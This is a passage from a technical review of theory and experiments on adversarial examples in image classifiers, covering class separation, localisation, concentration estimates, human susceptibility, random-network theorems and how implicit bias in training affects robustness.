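Once a few bad images are removed, every gap between images with different labels is larger than 2ε, where ε is the attack budget. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues removed three of 73,257 images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy picture. The result also depends on the budget. Some researchers attack MNIST with a budget of 0.4, which makes 2ε larger than the smallest gap in the training set.

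A gap in ℓ∞ distance is easy to achieve. Two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if they differ by that much in just one of their 3,072 pixel values.

The measurements also cover only the images in the collections, while the proof requires a gap between classes across all images that could occur. Adding images to a collection can shrink the smallest gap but never widen it. Yang and colleagues accept that their results do not guarantee perfect robustness on the full distribution, but they argue that nearly identical images from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

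A learner also can't tell from these gaps where to draw the boundary. If a classifier stores every training image and returns the label of the nearest one, no change within these budgets can alter the label it gives a stored image. But a new photograph of a dog may be about as far from the nearest stored dog as from the nearest stored cat, in which case a tiny change could alter its label. The nearest-class classifier avoids this problem only because it is defined using every possible image of each class.

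### Small volume and separation

Pal, Sulam and Vidal, in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer uses a property called localisation. In n dimensions, a class is localised if at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a region with volume at most C·exp(−εn), for some constant C. They call such data "concentrated", but this differs from concentration of measure.

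Their first theorem concerns inputs scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has a robust risk of at most δ at an ℓ2 budget of ε, then at least one class is localised with the same ε and δ. The proof has three steps:

1. The classifier withstands the adversary on at least 1 − δ of all inputs, so it must do at least that well on some class. Let F be the region that gets this class's label.
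2. Let S be the set of points that lie in F together with everything within ε of them. S contains at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Expanding S by ε keeps it inside F. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which limits how slowly volume can grow under expansion, S then has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume of F. This is less than exp(−εn).

With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, S takes up at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of F. This restriction is less severe than the figure suggests, since a ball of radius 0.99 takes up the same share of the volume of a ball of radius 1. The theorem's set-up also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because Pal and colleagues require the data to stay at least ε from the edge of the unit ball, which already confines every class to a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball's volume. The theorem improves only the constant C, replacing the volume of the whole ball with the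 volume of one label's region.

Localisation alone doesn't make a robust classifier possible, because two classes could occupy the same small region, so the second theorem also requires separation. Suppose each class has a region that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of any class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has a robust risk of at most δ + γ. It gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's region, after removing the overlaps. When δ and γ are both zero, this is the nearest-class argument again. The definition of this stronger property doesn't involve volume, so the classifier is possible because of the separation.

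Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere of radius 1. Points in the first class have distances from a pole, measured along the surface, that are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class becomes infinitely dense at the pole, so the sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, whose bound includes the peak density as a factor, guarantees nothing here.

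A classifier that cuts the sphere at distance 0.1 from the pole makes no errors, but an adversary with a budget ε of up to 0.1 can push a share 10ε of the first class across the cut. Moving the cut to 0.6 stops every member of the first class from crossing it with a budget of 0.5. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 from the pole, and less than 10⁻²⁰ of it is close enough to the cut to be vulnerable.

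### What localisation does to the cube theorem

Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the cube fails in the same way. Suppose a class lies entirely in a region of volume exp(−λn), where λ is its localisation exponent. Its average density over that region is exp(λn), so the peak density U is at least that large. Let m be the mean squared change per pixel value, so that ε² = nm. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues substitute these into the bound. At best, it then guarantees that the share of vulnerable inputs is at least

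1 − exp(n(λ − πm))/(2π√(nm)).

If λ is greater than πm, the exponential term grows with the dimension and the bound falls far below zero. Every probability is at least zero, so the theorem then gives no information.

It takes very little localisation to defeat the bound. In the earlier example of a class that fills a slightly smaller cube, a λ just above 0.002 is enough at an ℓ2 budget of 10.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues assembled three collections to estimate λ for real images. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images from ten image generators, and the task is to identify each image's generator. For each class, they found the directions in which its images vary most and least, then calculated the volume of the smallest box aligned with those directions that contains all the class's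 images.

| Collection | Average λ of a class, 32 × 32 pixels | Average λ of a class, 96 × 96 pixels | λ of the whole collection, 96 × 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

The smallest of these averages, 0.80, is hundreds of times larger than the value that makes the bound useless at a budget of 10. With λ = 0.80, the bound stays negative until the root-mean-square change reaches about 0.5 per pixel value, which is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

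Most of the localisation is common to all the images in a collection. At 96 × 96 pixels, the exponent for VegSeed as a whole is 2.31, and dividing the images into classes raises it by only 0.60. This is to be expected if the main cause is that neighbouring pixels are similar, which is true of photographs of every kind of seed. A small volume that arises in this way does little to separate the classes.

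A 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 values, but a VegSeed class has only 300 photographs. A box around fewer images than there are dimensions is flat in some directions, so it has zero volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals, which meant 100 variants of each VegSeed photograph. This is a serious weakness in the estimates, because the thickness of the box in many directions may depend more on these operations than on how seeds vary. The researchers describe the step as a numerical device that does not reproduce the true distribution.

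The rise in λ with resolution is especially doubtful. At 32 × 32 pixels there are about ten images for every dimension, but at 96 × 96 there is barely more than one. A sample with so few points per dimension looks flatter than the distribution it came from. For independent Gaussian data, this effect alone would raise the estimated λ by a little under 0.4 between the two sizes. The rise for VegSeed was 2.1, but variants of 300 photographs are far from independent, so the distortion could be much larger. The failure of the cube bound is more certain, because the bound would be useless at ordinary budgets even if λ had been overestimated a hundredfold.

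### Are images concentrated?

Other theorems depend on concentration of measure in the data themselves. Images lack this property if even one set with, say, 5% of the probability still has a small probability after it is expanded.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues searched for such sets in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). For the ℓ∞ distance, they grouped the images in the most crowded parts of a collection into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They adjusted the boxes so that the error set held about as many images as a good classifier gets wrong. Then they expanded the error set by the budget and counted how many images from a separate test set fell inside it.

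The estimate provably converges to the true concentration as the numbers of boxes and images grow together, provided that the search finds the best boxes. In practice, the search relies on rules of thumb, so it may miss better sets. Any set it finds shows that, apart from sampling error, a robust risk as low as the one measured for that set is possible, but a lower one may be possible too.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses half-spaces instead of boxes. The distance from any image to a half-space's boundary has an exact formula, and half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets for some Gaussian distributions. The search tries boundaries at right angles to the directions in which the images vary most, and to modified versions of those directions.

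They checked both methods on 30,000 points from a 784-dimensional Gaussian distribution, for which the right answer is known. With an error set of 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the true minimum after expansion is 25.95%. Half-spaces gave 26.37%, while boxes gave 89.75%. The two methods also gave very different results on images:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Boxes: error set before and after expansion | Half-spaces: error set before and after expansion |
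|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Robust risk can never be lower than the ordinary error rate. For a classifier that misclassifies 5.22% of CIFAR-10 images, the lowest possible robust risk at a budget of 8/255 is therefore between 5.22% and about 6.28%. A better search could change the estimate by only about one percentage point. CIFAR-10 images are barely concentrated at this budget.

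For example, a classifier might fail only on the brightest 5% of photographs. In the earlier cube, whose coordinates were independent, shifting every coordinate by 0.03 could move almost any input across a threshold on the average coordinate. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so average brightness varies much more from picture to picture. The same shift would make this classifier fail on only slightly more than 5% of them.

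The better estimates also changed the interpretation of an earlier result. Using boxes, the 2019 study by Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable robust risk on MNIST as 8.28%, for a budget of 0.3 and the same ordinary error rate as a leading defended network. The network's measured risk was 10.70%, so it seemed close to the limit. But the half-space estimate for a similar error rate is below 2%, so concentration can't account for most of the network's failures.

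### Where classifiers make their errors

The low estimates refer to error sets that no ordinary classifier would have. Zhang and Evans (2021) object in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the concentration function does not depend on the labels.

Two Gaussian clouds of points, one for each class, illustrate the problem. The set that grows most slowly is a half-space on the far side of one cloud, where every point is easy to classify. A sensible classifier gets those points right and makes its errors between the clouds, where small changes matter more.

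For a more realistic limit, they used labels that many people had given to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They scored each image as 1 − p + q, where p is the share of people who chose the official label and q is the largest share who chose any other label. An image scores 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. The average over all test images was below 0.1, but the images that leading defended networks got wrong averaged between 0.17 and 0.23.

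Zhang and Evans then restricted the search to error sets with an average score of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an ordinary error rate of 8% and a budget of 8/255, the estimated limit on robust accuracy fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

The objection is sound, but 82% is not a proven ceiling. It comes from the best error set the search found, and a better one may exist. The search also used boxes, which had performed much worse than half-spaces on the unrestricted problem. And the restriction narrows the question, because the limit would apply only to classifiers that make the same kinds of errors as today's networks.

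### Attacks at higher resolution

In the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, attacks became easier as resolution increased, whereas they should have become harder if localisation made images safe. The researchers shrank the images in three collections to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels, so that the subject of each picture stayed the same. For each collection and size, they trained four network designs, each without a defence and with each of three defences, making 192 networks in all. One defence, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images. The other two clean up the input by compressing it or removing noise.

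They attacked each network by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that most increased its error, and recorded the smallest change that fooled it on each image. The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The ℓ2 distances follow from the mean squared changes.

| Collection | Mean squared change per pixel value, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change per pixel value, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 distance, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 distance, 400 × 400 |
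|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and more than 20 for ResynthDB, but the ℓ2 distance rose in all three collections. "Easier" here means that the change is smaller relative to the image, whose ℓ2 norm grows about sixfold between the two sizes. This is the right comparison for an adversary who wants to keep the change invisible, but it isn't evidence that images move closer to the boundary in absolute terms.

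The trend is weaker than we would expect from concentration on the cube. The larger images have 39 times as many pixel values. In the cube theorem, the ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example stays constant when the density limit is fixed. If it stayed constant here too, the mean squared change per pixel value would fall by a factor of 39.

Some of the trend may instead arise because an adversary can control finer detail in a larger picture. One of the four designs uses CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, which resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it. Although the network's input size was fixed, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version on VegSeed still fell by a factor of ten between the smallest and largest images.

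As expected, forcing a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) took a larger change than causing any wrong label (an untargeted attack). At 64 × 64 pixels, the mean squared change was 3.5 to 3.8 times as large for targeted attacks. By 400 × 400, the ratio had fallen to 2.3 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30, and the targeted version of the cube theorem does predict a decrease. For ResynthDB, the ratio fell at first but ended at 3.9. Even where the trend matches the prediction, it only weakly supports the theorem, because these images badly violate its density condition.

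The experiments measure how easily known attacks fool particular networks, but the theorems are about every possible classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the design of the networks.

### Can small changes fool people?

A theorem about every classifier also covers human vision, at least if a person's usual answer to each picture counts as a label. Fawzi and colleagues accept this for their own theorem. So either people are vulnerable to perturbations of the same size as machines are, or photographs fail to meet at least one of the theorem's conditions. Pal and colleagues point out that people classify images robustly, and they use the second possibility as a motivation for their work.

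Testing whether people have adversarial examples is difficult. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a convincing human adversarial example would be a small change that makes someone see, for instance, a picture of bananas as a crocodile. The usual attacks need gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the answer, and no one can read these from a brain. People's answers also vary at random and depend on what they have just seen. Researchers therefore search for changes that fool artificial networks and then test whether the same changes affect people.

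In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye to each of ten networks, then attacked all ten at once. They showed the altered pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then showed a pattern that cut off further processing. Each person had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice the change.

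People made more errors on the attacked pictures than on the originals, including 29 of the 35 people in the session with cats and dogs. As a control, the experimenters turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size and texture the same. People were more accurate with the flipped version, so general damage to the image can't explain the whole effect. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane. They chose the attack's target label more than half the time.

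With unlimited time, people generally gave the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may use its feedback connections to correct the error, in which case human vision really is more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable to other changes that attacks on these networks don't produce.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found support for the second explanation in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used adversarially trained networks to find changes to images, then showed the changed images to 119 people, each image for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were meant to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Changes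 of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a real picture of the target animal.

A budget of 30 is fairly small by some standards. Two typical photographs of this size are about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 doesn't change what people see. The effect was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on an extremely brief glimpse. Elsayed and colleagues used a larger budget, equivalent to an ℓ2 distance of 48.7 according to *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022). But that paper points out that with an ℓ2 budget above 20, an adversary can fool people simply by pasting in an object from another class.

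The people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment may not have made mistakes. If most viewers see a cat in a picture that began as a dog, one could say that the picture now shows a cat. The changed picture is then an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition but not under the error-region definition, because human judgement supplies the true label. The experiment does show that people can put two pictures in different categories even when they are within a distance of 30 of each other. A theorem that guaranteed adversarial examples at this distance would therefore be consistent with human vision, but the examples might be correctly labelled.

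Undefended networks fail at much smaller budgets. In the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, a root-mean-square change of about 0.0014 per pixel value made an undefended network fail on 90% of 256 × 256 food photographs. The change that disrupted 90% of human answers was about 0.077, more than fifty times larger. The pictures and tasks were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but no one in these experiments was fooled by changes as small as those that fool undefended networks. If people are robust to changes that small, natural images must violate at least one condition of any theorem that rules out such robustness. This is consistent with the measurements of localisation and concentration.

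But these experiments can only give a lower limit on human vulnerability, because the search depends on how closely a network resembles human vision. Before 2023, the evidence suggested that people were stable against every change up to a length of 30, but a search with a better-chosen network overturned that. Gaziv and colleagues found that a change still had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on a second adversarially trained network. They expect other models to match human vision more closely, and a search with one of those might find smaller changes that work on people.

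## Must neural networks of the usual kinds have adversarial examples?

The theorems that cover every classifier make assumptions about how the data are spread, and photographs seem to violate them. Other research makes assumptions about the classifier instead. Many of the resulting theorems hold for any input, so they apply even where a robust classifier exists.

### A random linear classifier

The simplest neural network labels an input x by the sign of a single weighted sum w·x, where w is a list of d weights. The distance from x to the boundary between the two labels is |w·x|/‖w‖. If the direction of w is random, the d terms of w·x mostly cancel, leaving a total of about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The distance is therefore about ‖x‖/√d, or 0.26% of the input's length when d is 150,528. At that d, a change of 0.17% is enough to flip the label for half of all weight vectors, and 0.66% is enough for 99%.

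Such a small change is enough because a change parallel to w pushes every term of w·x in the same direction, so none cancel. Random noise of the same length typically shifts w·x only about 1/388 as much. This fits the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, in which random noise caused no errors.

The factor √d also appeared in the theorems about Gaussian data, but there the input was random and the classifier arbitrary, while here the classifier is random and the input can be any picture. Because a classifier with random weights is right only by luck, "adversarial example" can only mean a slightly changed input that gets a different prediction.

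### Deep networks with random weights

Training usually starts from random weights, so theorems about random networks describe networks before they have learned anything. Many networks use the ReLU rule, under which a neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is almost linear near a given input, though it isn't linear overall.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows how three facts carry the linear argument over. Let the sign of the output f(x) be the label, and scale the input so that a typical entry has size 1, which gives x a length of about √d. With high probability:

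1. The output is small. |f(x)| is at most some constant a.
2. The gradient is large. The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each entry of x, and its length is at least some constant C.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, it differs from its starting value by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays at least 2C/3 while an adversary follows the gradient for a distance of 2a/C. The output moves by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign flips. Neither a nor C depends on d, so the distance stays constant while the length of the input grows like √d.

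In a ReLU network without biases (constants added to the weighted sums), f(x) equals the dot product of x with the gradient, and random weights give the gradient a random direction. The first two facts then hold for the same reason as in the linear case. The third is harder to prove because the gradient changes abruptly whenever a neuron switches on or off. But a tiny change to the input can switch only the few neurons whose sums are very close to zero.

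Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first theorem of this kind for the ℓ2 distance in fully connected networks, where each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Their proof needs only a weaker form of the third fact, that the gradient stays large near x. To guarantee this, they assumed a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any input distribution, almost every such network then changes its label on almost every input x under some perturbation of size about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient descent with small enough steps finds such a perturbation.

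*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) drops the requirement that layers get narrower. Its theorem allows any widths within a polynomial factor of each other, and a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. The number of layers must still be fixed as d grows. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network with enough layers can compute almost the same output for every input, which makes it robust but useless, like a constant classifier.

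In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any continuous activation, the function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. The earlier limits had left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are more robust. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input x. This is hard to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. However, the gradient at x depends on the first layer's weights in a limited way, so the proof can still use most of the randomness in those weights to analyse the altered input.

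### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers have often been convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the theory to convolutional networks with random weights, using a geometric argument. Rotating the first layer's weights gives an equally likely network, so testing a fixed picture on a random network is equivalent to testing a randomly rotated picture on a fixed network. Random rotations have concentration of measure, so most rotated pictures lie close to a rotated picture with the other label.

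These rotations mix the channels at each position, such as the red, green and blue values of a pixel. The guaranteed distance shrinks as the number of channels grows, so the guarantee is weak for a colour photograph, which has only three. For activations that change sign when their input does, the formula with three channels gives a positive probability only for changes at least 2.7 times as long as the picture itself, which is too large to be useful. The theorem also formally requires an even number of channels, and its proof does not show how to find the change.

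In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel reduced the distance to about ‖x‖/√N, where N is the number of values in the input across all positions and channels. This is essentially the smallest possible distance, since even a random linear classifier needs a change of that order. Their theorem holds with probability at least 95%, and one gradient step finds the change. But it requires a fixed depth and an activation smoother than ReLU, though they conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

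The theorem also requires every layer, including the input, to have at least a constant times log P channels, where P is the number of positions. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, log P is about 11, so a colour photograph, which has 3 channels, qualifies only if the unspecified constant is small. The number of channels also can't grow much from one layer to the next, but image networks commonly go from 3 to 64 in their first layer.

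The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires networks even further from practical sizes. It assumes that the input dimension and every layer's width are at least (Cℓ·log D)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width or dimension, and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, that layer would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ neurons. Mathematicians rarely try to find the smallest width that works in proofs of this kind, so the figure isn't evidence that smaller networks are safe. But the theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit and doesn't cover any network that someone could build.

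Daniely and Schacham trained small networks, with two to eight layers, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, after scaling each image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The theory for random networks suggests a distance of about one. The result is roughly what we would expect if training preserved much of the near-linearity, but Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether it does.

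### How training can lead to a fragile network

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data perfectly. A training method tends to favor some of these over others, and researchers call this tendency the method's implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

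They studied two-layer ReLU networks, whose output is Σ vⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Multiplying all the parameters by the same positive number changes the size of the output but not the label. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, standard training keeps making the parameters larger, because larger outputs reduce the loss, but the ratios between the parameters converge.

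Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that gradient flow approaches a network that satisfies the first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions, for a minimization problem. The problem is to minimize the sum of squared parameters among all networks that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The network that gradient flow approaches may not be the true minimum.

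For a linear classifier, keeping the weights small in this way also puts the boundary as far as possible from the training data. With two layers, the two aims can conflict. Suppose there are 200 training points in 784 dimensions, 100 with each label. Each point has length 28 and is at right angles to all the others. Here are two networks that classify them perfectly:

| Network | Sum of squared parameters | Change needed to flip a training point |
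|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with a bias that keeps it off elsewhere | About 401 | More than 7 |
| One neuron per class, pointing along the sum of that class's points | About 1.4 | About 2 |

The second network needs far fewer neurons because each one covers 100 points. But an adversary can move an input slightly toward every point in the other class and slightly away from every point in its own. These small movements add up because they all affect the same two neurons. In the first network, they don't add up this way because the biases keep the other neurons off.

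Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying the KKT conditions has this weakness. Suppose the m training points have length √d and m is at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)), where q is the largest absolute dot product between any two of the points. Then an adversary can flip the label of every training point with a single vector z, by subtracting it from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones. If each label has at least a fixed share of the points, z has length at most of order √(d/m). By contrast, the robust network withstands changes of order √d.

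The theorem holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, if training reaches a low enough loss. The vector z is a multiple of the signed sum of the training points, so the same perturbation fools every network that training might approach. This agrees with experiments in which one perturbation often works on many images and often transfers from one network to another.

The limit on m means the dataset can have at most about a third as many points as dimensions, and the theorem covers only changes to training points. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same vector still flipped almost every label when the dataset had many more than d points.

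### From training points to new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions for data that form k Gaussian clusters. The cluster centres lie at distance √d from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The training set can be far larger than d, but it needs at least k·(ln d)² examples, which is enough to include some from every cluster.

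With high probability, the network that gradient flow approaches labels almost all new inputs correctly. Yet if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a single vector of length about √(d/k) changes the network's label on almost all of them. There is a two-layer network that withstands changes of length √d/8 on almost all inputs. When the clusters are tight, even the simple method of copying the nearest training example's label withstands changes of order √d, which makes it much more robust than the network from gradient flow.

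Width makes no difference in this theorem either. Robustness may require extra parameters, but they aren't sufficient if training leads to the wrong network.

The condition on the data is strict. If the centres are exactly at right angles and a typical point is about 1 unit from its centre, the theorem allows at most 9 clusters in 3,072 dimensions and 309 in 150,528. If the points are about √d from their centres, the widest spread the theorem ever allows, no data in either dimension qualify.

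Photographs are unlikely to satisfy this condition. Pixel values are never negative, so most pairs of unprocessed photographs have large positive dot products. Subtracting the average image helps, but neighbouring pixels remain similar, so photographs still vary mainly in a limited number of directions.

### Networks that become robust without a defence

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation for a similar kind of data, with K cluster centres of length 1 at right angles to each other. They showed that a ReLU network whose neurons point towards the average of each class can be fooled by a perturbation of length about 1/√K, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters.

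Their alternative, polynomial ReLU, raises each neuron's response to a power p and rescales it, which reduces the response to inputs poorly aligned with the neuron. They showed that if each neuron points towards one cluster centre and p is at least 2, the network withstands changes of almost 0.71. This is half the distance between two centres, so no accurate classifier could reliably do better.

To see why the power helps, suppose a change of length 0.5 raises the response of 100 neurons for the wrong class from 0 to 0.05. Under ordinary ReLU, these responses add up to 5, which outweighs a correct response of about 1. If the network squares them first, they add up to only 0.25, so an adversary can no longer gain much by combining many small effects.

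Min and Vidal proved these distances for networks whose weights they had chosen. They conjectured that gradient flow from small random weights would find the averaged network under ReLU and the robust one under polynomial ReLU with p at least 3. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), they then proved that a two-layer polynomial-ReLU network learns an optimally robust classifier from such clusters without training on adversarial examples. In their summary of the work, they also cite a 2025 proof that gradient descent from small weights leads a ReLU network to the averaged solution.

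Gradient training therefore doesn't always produce the fragility that Frei and colleagues found, because the activation matters too. But the argument that polynomial ReLU removes this fragility assumes the same idealised clusters as their result, so it doesn't follow that polynomial ReLU would make a network for photographs optimally robust.

Training can also approach a robust network too slowly to help much. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two ReLU neurons trained on two points, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights, the error remaining after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. Halving the error means squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

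This also limits how far the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues apply to practical training. The theorems describe the network that gradient flow approaches in the limit, and a real network may still be far from it when training stops. Experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest that the weakness appears in practice, but their theorem doesn't establish when.

### Adversarial training and transformers

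These training theorems concern ordinary training. Adversarial training, which uses attacked examples, changes the problem gradient descent solves. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies this for logistic regression, a linear classifier, with ℓ∞ attacks. Gradient descent tends towards the direction that maximises the margin against attacked inputs, so for linear models the implicit bias favours robustness.

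*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends such results to a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models and many image classifiers. It proves that gradient flow on the last layer leads to the best possible robust classifier as the training data grow. The proof keeps the other weights fixed, and the transformer leaves out the usual softmax step, which turns scores into proportions.

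Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, kept the softmax in a two-layer model. Each of their artificial images consists of a few patches. One patch contains one of two signals, μ₊ or μ₋, which shows the true label, and the others contain only noise. If the signal is strong enough and the adversary can change each patch by at most τ, adversarial training achieves a robust error on new images of at most

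exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²),

where C is a constant, d is the dimension of a patch, SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, and ‖μ‖ is the length of either signal. Once τ exceeds about ‖μ‖/log h, where h is the size of the attention layer's internal vectors, attention barely learns and the model behaves like a linear classifier. It can still be robust.

The formula can't hold for every τ below ‖μ‖. The two signals are at right angles, so at τ = 0.71‖μ‖ an adversary can move both to their midpoint and make the classes indistinguishable. The theorem limits τ to at most an unspecified constant times ‖μ‖, and that constant must be smaller than 0.71 to avoid a contradiction.

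### Which trained networks the theorems cover

| Theorem | Network | Data | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, any width | Few points, nearly at right angles | Gradient flow, in the limit | Fragile on training points |
| Frei and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, any width | Gaussian clusters with centres nearly at right angles | Gradient flow, in the limit | Fragile on new inputs |
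| Min and Vidal (2025) | Two-layer polynomial ReLU | Gaussian clusters with centres at right angles | Gradient flow | Optimally robust |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simplified two-layer transformer | A signal patch and noise patches | Adversarial training by gradient descent | Robust to moderate changes |

None of these theorems covers a modern trained model. An image classifier today typically has dozens of layers and learns from photographs over a limited number of steps. The convergence theorem that Vardi, Frei and their colleagues use applies to some deeper ReLU networks, but their proofs of fragility hold only for two-layer networks.

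Common components also break the assumptions. The convergence theorem requires that multiplying all the parameters by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Softmax attention doesn't have this property. Many models are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that Adam's different implicit bias may invalidate guarantees derived from gradient flow.

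Bastounis and colleagues describe an instability result for networks of fixed size, but it doesn't fill the gap because it guarantees only that some troublesome dataset exists, not that photographs are such a dataset. Zhang and colleagues describe provable robustness guarantees for general transformers as an open problem.

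## Can a robust classifier exist and still be out of reach?

Even when a robust classifier exists, a learner may have too few examples to identify it, too small a network to represent it, or too little computing time to find it. Theorists have proved that each of these problems can occur, but mostly for data and tasks much simpler or stranger than those in photo classification.

### The cost in examples

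*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). For a photograph with 150,528 values, d^(1/4) is about 20, so the noise in any one coordinate can be much larger than the signal.

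A single labelled example is still enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error. The learner multiplies the example by its label, 1 or −1, and uses the result as the weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but over many coordinates the noise largely cancels and the signal adds up.

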